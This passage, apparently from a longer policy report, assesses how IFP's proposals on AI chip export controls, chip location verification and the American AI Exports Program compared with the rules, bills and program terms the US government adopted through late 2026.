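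BIS collected comments on the diffusion rule in docket BIS-2025-0001. Research groups filed there too, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*. Searches found no IFP filing in that docket or in later BIS dockets. IFP sent its proposals for the rule to OSTP while BIS was still taking comments.

The withdrawal made the LPP loophole irrelevant, but not in the way IFP wanted, because LPP was an exception to a limit that BIS had stopped enforcing. A buyer in Malaysia could now generally order as many chips as it liked without a license, so it no longer needed 60 shell companies. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a license, which BIS confirmed a year later in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

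BIS also dropped its best example of a conditional control, a provision of the diffusion rule that let some data center operators import more chips if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS had named ping-based location checks as one way to verify this.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House took up part of the idea again. It told agencies to explore location verification for advanced chips but did not offer companies easier exports in return.

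### The H200 rule of January 2026

IFP published further analysis in late 2025 but did not file it in any agency's docket. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) assessed possible sales of the B30A, a planned chip from NVIDIA's newest generation. The administration decided in November not to export such a chip. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published on December 7, examined the older but still powerful H200. IFP expected developers to keep training leading models with chips of that generation throughout 2026. Shortly after the paper came out, the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports.

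The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licenses for such chips, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's memory bandwidth was below 6.5 terabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000. BIS issued this as a final rule without inviting comments, as the Export Control Reform Act allows.

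IFP wanted to restrict chips with bandwidth above 2 terabytes per second. BIS instead set a ceiling, more than three times as high, below which it might approve chips that were already restricted. The H200 and the H20 both fall in the range that IFP wanted to keep out of China.

BIS attached conditions to the licenses. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, much as BIS had proposed for American cloud providers in 2024. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

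That last condition could still allow a large number of chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that NVIDIA might have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, half of which would be 1 million. IFP had estimated that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions, a figure the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited.

The rule therefore has the form of a conditional control but differs from IFP's proposal in two ways. Most of its conditions concern supplies, testing and customers, and none of those listed requires a chip that can report its location. BIS also applied the rule to China, for which Burga had specifically ruled out such exemptions.

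### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS moved back toward tighter controls on November 19, 2026. It had told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that guidance, customers could still get computing power by renting it, which BIS had asked the public about in 2023.

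The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license if they know chips will go to a data center providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that already provides this much has 90 days to get a license. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

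"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, at the rate that made 26.9 million TPP equal to 1,700 chips. BIS counts linked data centers together, so splitting one network across several buildings does not avoid the limit. Chinese customers could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers. This resembles the shell-company problem, although unconnected chips are much less useful for training a single large model.

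IFP's March 2025 comment did not propose controls on remote access. The rule's other main restriction, which is closer to IFP's concerns, now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Burga had named the first four as possible smuggling hubs, along with India and the Philippines, but had not named Brazil.

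BIS made the requirement stricter than Burga's cap, since local companies need a license to import even 200 chips. It exempted companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the sales. Chips with location verification get no similar exemption, so the rule gives manufacturers little of the incentive IFP wanted to create.

The rule also formally ended the diffusion rule, but BIS kept a few parts of it. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS removed several license exceptions and kept one for chip manufacturing, so LPP is probably among those removed.

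BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Dille (2026) described the rule in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* as the first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both accounts point to causes other than IFP's comment. BIS is accepting comments in docket BIS-2026-0628 until January 19, 2027, so IFP can still respond to this rule directly.

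### The Chip Security Act and the industry's objections

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. IFP had instead wanted to reward companies for adding such a feature.

Burga was wary of compulsory features because the government might force companies to use technology that was not ready. He made an exception for ping-based location checks, which he thought could run on functions advanced chips already had.

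The Semiconductor Industry Association disagreed, and in March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed reporting by MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment. Foster's account supports Burga's view, but it is not a public test of the technology.

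Companies also feared that tracking features would make chips less secure. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a back door or kill switch would give hackers a way in. IFP had said in its comment that security features must not include insecure back doors or kill switches, because they would erode trust in American technology. This answers the concern fairly well for a ping, which neither reads the chip's data nor controls the chip. It is a weaker answer for "offline licensing", another feature on IFP's list, which requires a chip to have a valid license to keep running at full performance. A hacker who could cancel those licenses could slow down a customer's entire data center.

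The argument about lost sales is harder for IFP to answer. Its exemptions would preserve sales in allied and neutral countries, but the industry also wants to sell to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* presents the case that strict controls may fail to hold China back while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That case assumed that AI progress had plateaued. AI has since advanced rapidly, which strengthens the security case for the controls but does not reduce the lost sales.

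The bill may not lead to ping-based checks even if Congress passes it. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several options, including ping-based checks and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. CNAS had recommended random inspections in its 2024 comment. If the department chose inspections, manufacturers would also have less reason to build new features into their chips.

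In early December 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense authorization act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to start requiring the checks.

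## The December 2025 comment on the American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department promotes AI exports as well as restricting them. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320, which he signed on July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. The program helps companies sell "full-stack" packages, which cover everything a foreign customer needs to use AI. Each package has five layers:

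1. chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services and networking
2. data pipelines and labeling systems
3. AI models
4. security for the models and the systems around them
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Groups of companies, called consortia, propose the packages. They must name target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help they want. The government can then support the packages it selects with loans, political risk insurance, feasibility studies and diplomacy, but export controls still apply.

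The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes American exports, published its RFI on October 28, 2025, a week after the order's deadline for inviting proposals. The Federal Register notice has 28 questions, including whether a consortium should need a minimum number of members and which countries should have priority. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) extended the comment deadline to December 13, and the agency received 238 comments.

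IFP filed its comment in December and later published it online with minor edits to reflect newer events. The details below follow the online version, so some figures may differ from those in the docket. IFP made nine recommendations and added two appendices, one on security and one on measuring success.

### Cloud services and sovereignty

The order did not make clear whether companies had to sell hardware to foreign customers or could keep the hardware and rent out its use. IFP wanted Commerce to count cloud services run by American companies, and ideally to favor them in countries that are not close allies. It gave four reasons:

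- A provider can often serve a new customer from an existing data center, while a new one can take years to build.
- The provider can add capacity as demand grows.
- Customers keep paying for computing power, software and applications, so a Chinese competitor has to match all three. A customer that owns American chips can run Chinese software on them.
- The provider can check who its customers are, keep records of use and cut off access. It also keeps the chips, which makes them harder to smuggle.

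The last two advantages also give foreign governments reasons to hesitate. IFP warned that most countries want American technology without depending on it, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing. A service that is hard to leave, and that an American company can switch off, is close to what such governments fear. IFP advised American diplomats to avoid talking about "dominance" and to let companies show how their products solve local problems.

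It also suggested two ways for providers to reassure customers. They could build data centers in the customer's country, which would satisfy laws that require data to stay there. Only 33 countries hosted any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. Providers could also offer confidential computing, in which the chip protects data while processing it, so that a government can run sensitive work privately on a foreign company's machines. Neither measure stops the provider from ending the service, so a government that mainly fears being cut off would still have reason to buy its own hardware.

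Other commenters were less willing to accommodate sovereignty. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* that "AI sovereignty" policies are almost always protectionist in effect. It would welcome countries into the program only if they did not exclude American companies or favor their own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) likewise urges the government to push back against data localization laws, which can make AI services prohibitively expensive. IFP's approach would let companies sell before those laws change, but the companies would have to pay for local data centers.

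IFP believed that the United States could still influence the terms because China had few chips to export. It cited estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and put American vendors' output at about 11 million, at least 13 times as many. The American figure assumes that output grew 50% a year from 4.8 million chips in 2023. Neither count adjusts for differences in the chips' computing power.

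Foreign buyers may also doubt what a company tells them about its model. IFP proposed "sovereign evaluation toolkits" of hardware and software for testing a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and compliance with local law. Confidential computing would let a buyer run the tests on its own premises without seeing the model's weights. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would lead the design. Buyers could run the same tests on Chinese models and compare the results.

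### Smaller packages and single companies

A stalled project in Kenya showed the risk of building too big. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1 GW data center there in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because commercial demand was too low.

IFP wanted companies to offer smaller packages that could grow, such as an "AI in a box" that combines hardware and software and can run without an outside connection. Commerce would have to drop the requirement that every package include data center storage. IFP also wanted Commerce to allow fiber-optic cables and power equipment in the packages.

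Chinese companies already sell such boxes, though mostly at home. Huawei and iFlytek advertise one in nearly 70 foreign countries. Each machine has 16 chips, so by IFP's calculation one sale in each of 70 countries would total only 1,120 chips. The boxes might become a source of competition, but China had not yet captured the market with them.

IFP also objected to making every company join a consortium. Many large American companies could supply a full package alone, and a group would have to settle who leads it and who bears the risk. IFP would have required consortia only when foreign companies took part, with Americans in the majority. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, the technology trade group similarly asked Commerce to admit any single company that could deliver or integrate the whole stack.

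### How far the money would go

Two federal lenders would probably finance the program. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) supports private investment in developing countries, and the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) finances purchases of American exports. Together they had about $305 billion in authorized funding for the next six years. IFP pointed out that this was less than half of the $650 billion it expected large US cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026.

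That comparison is between six years of federal financing and one year of private investment. Spread evenly over six years, the $305 billion is about $51 billion a year, or 8% of the companies' expected investment. EXIM's leaders had also signaled that they might put all of the bank's remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals. That would leave DFC's $205 billion, which is about $34 billion a year, or 5%, and DFC has many other projects to support.

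Federal money could still matter more than these percentages suggest. The companies' $650 billion includes spending on data centers in the United States, so the government's share of investment abroad could be larger. Insurance can also attract private money. IFP cited a 2023 analysis in which DFC's top insured projects raised four to five times as much private capital as DFC had at risk.

Diplomats' time was also limited. American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before the May 2025 agreements, and they could not do the same with dozens of countries at once.

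### Which countries should come first

IFP wanted to use this money and time where American companies were weak or faced strong Chinese competition. It looked for countries that met three conditions:

- a projected GDP above $150 billion in 2030 and a population above 50 million;
- a score of at least 50% for technology on the China Index, a measure of Chinese influence;
- a position between the United States and China, which ruled out close American allies and adversaries.

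Eleven countries qualified. IFP dropped Mexico, where the United States already has strong leverage, and Pakistan, which it considered less ready for AI and perhaps too closely tied to China. Its examples of good targets included Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It advised against subsidizing sales to the European Union, where American companies already led, or to the Gulf states, where they were expanding quickly.

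IFP recommended starting with a few large partnerships and adding some smaller ones, perhaps in Thailand or the Philippines. A successful large partnership in Brazil or Indonesia would help persuade Congress to provide more money, while smaller deals might show results sooner and do less damage if they failed.

The Center for Data Innovation also wanted to focus on difficult markets, but questioned looking for countries that meet several goals at once. A country that offers modest commercial and strategic gains may be a worse choice than two countries that each offer a large gain of one kind. IFP's three conditions could exclude both.

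CCIA wanted a longer list that included the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as emerging markets. Part of this disagreement is about the type of help, since CCIA mainly wanted the government to help companies with regulation in rich countries and with financing in poorer ones. Helping with European regulation would use little of the lending that IFP wanted to save for contested markets, though it would still take officials' time.

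### Security conditions

IFP wanted minimum security measures for packages that gave a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Companies that met these measures from the start would be better prepared if the government later tightened export controls. Small exports would face few restrictions.

Appendix A lists six measures, modeled on a BIS program for approved data centers:

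- a security plan for staff, buildings and computer systems, including how to report incidents;
- a commitment to use the equipment only for approved commercial purposes;
- a requirement to keep hardware at the approved location;
- prompt notice to BIS if the hardware changes owners or someone may have diverted it;
- records of what arrived, when it arrived and where it is;
- a right for BIS to inspect the sites and records.

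In high-risk countries, companies might also have to meet stricter federal standards for cybersecurity and buildings, including FedRAMP High for cloud services. Chipmakers would have to add location verification, and the government could make exports conditional on the partner country acting against smuggling. BIS could process license applications faster for packages that met the conditions, much as IFP's conditional export controls would have rewarded secure chips.

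CCIA opposed chip features for continuous location tracking or remote "kill switches", arguing that they would raise costs and drive customers to other suppliers. IFP noted that NVIDIA had already implemented location verification on its Blackwell chips. This weakens the cost objection, but customers might still distrust a chip that reports its location.

### Measuring success

IFP argued that announced investments mean little if a data center never opens or is half empty. Appendix B proposes tracking how long projects take to start serving customers, how much of their capacity is in use, and whether they reach their planned size and become profitable without further federal financing. Commerce would also look at how long contracts last, whether they are renewed, and whether foreign partners adopt American or international security standards. To limit paperwork, companies could report some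 figures in broad ranges, such as 70–80% of capacity in use.

The hardest thing to measure is how much the program itself achieved. IFP suggested calculating the computing power built per dollar of government spending. It acknowledged that the program should not get full credit for a $10 billion data center if the government had contributed only $1. As one simple solution, it suggested multiplying a project's computing power by the government's share of the financing.

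Combining the two calculations cancels out the government's contribution. Suppose a data center has computing power C and total cost T, and the government contributes G. Its adjusted computing power is C × G/T. Dividing by government spending, G, leaves C/T. A $10 billion data center would therefore get the same score whether the government contributed $1 or $5 billion. The score would measure how cheaply the project provided computing power, but not whether the company would have built it anyway. IFP also pointed to the more detailed methods development banks use to assess whether public support made a project happen sooner or attracted other investors.

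IFP took this appendix from a longer memo by Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy. Winter-Levy and Tawil later warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026) that the program might simply approve deals that companies would have pursued without it.

### Commerce's terms

Commerce announced in March 2026 that it would invite proposals, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). It accepted them from April 1 to June 30. The terms, set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), matched some of IFP's requests:

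| IFP's request | Commerce's terms |
|---|---|
| Count US-operated cloud services | Included cloud services in the first layer, but gave them no preference |
| Allow varied packages | Required all five layers, interpreted "expansively", with no minimum size |
| Supply tools for testing models | No such requirement |
| Set minimum security measures | Asked companies to describe their own measures |
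| Measure results | Set no success metrics |
| Let American companies apply alone | Required no minimum number of members |
| Put contested markets first | Accepted any market, but generally favored those where US help could affect the choice of supplier |

A company could apply alone only if it was the largest provider, by value, in all five layers, so a software company that relied mainly on another firm's hardware might still need that firm as a partner. The RFI already included a question about a minimum number of members, and CCIA had made the same request as IFP, so this change is weak evidence of IFP's influence.

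The Commerce Department required an American company to lead each consortium and generally expected at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States, though a package that fell short could still qualify. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted few domestic-content rules, or none. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" could provide most of the hardware layer or the AI models for its own country. This could reassure a government that wanted local control, but IFP had suggested doing so with local data centers and confidential computing instead.

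On security, the International Trade Administration barred members, subcontractors and local partners controlled by "countries of concern". It also considered whether companies followed American or comparable cybersecurity standards. It did not adopt the inspection rights, resale limits or location checks in Appendix A, though BIS can attach conditions to individual export licenses.

### The first 33 packages

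Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times as many as officials had expected. They also worried that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for their growing commercial work, a shortage IFP had anticipated. Commerce official David Fogel called the effort "a race America has to win", the kind of message IFP thought would put off countries that did not want to choose a side.

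Commerce named the first 33 packages on November 16, 2026, about four and a half months after applications closed. By then it had renamed the program the American SI ("super intelligence") Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a package from the software company Salesforce that runs on Salesforce's cloud platform and uses models from Salesforce and other companies. Its selection shows that a cloud-based package can qualify. Salesforce says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so without measures like those in Appendix B, it will be hard to tell which new sales the program made possible.

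On November 30, Commerce began taking applications for single deals that do not need all five layers. This is closer to the flexibility IFP wanted, because a company can now offer only the parts a customer needs.

The Center for Data Innovation had warned against turning the program into a gatekeeper for deals that companies could make themselves. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls Commerce's export office the "primary national gateway" for selling American AI abroad. But companies do not need the program's approval to export, and Commerce kept the right to help those outside it. The program could still give selected companies an advantage, since they may get faster license reviews and more help from diplomats.

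The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule increased that advantage, because its new license requirement covers Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, which IFP had named as possible early partners. The rule generally exempts American-owned companies, so an American cloud provider can expand there more easily than a local company can buy its own chips. The rule therefore favors the cloud services IFP preferred, but it may strengthen local worries about depending on American companies.

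The government also kept working on a market that IFP considered a low priority for the program. In November, it agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal may be separate from the Exports Program and so not use its financing, but it still took officials' time.
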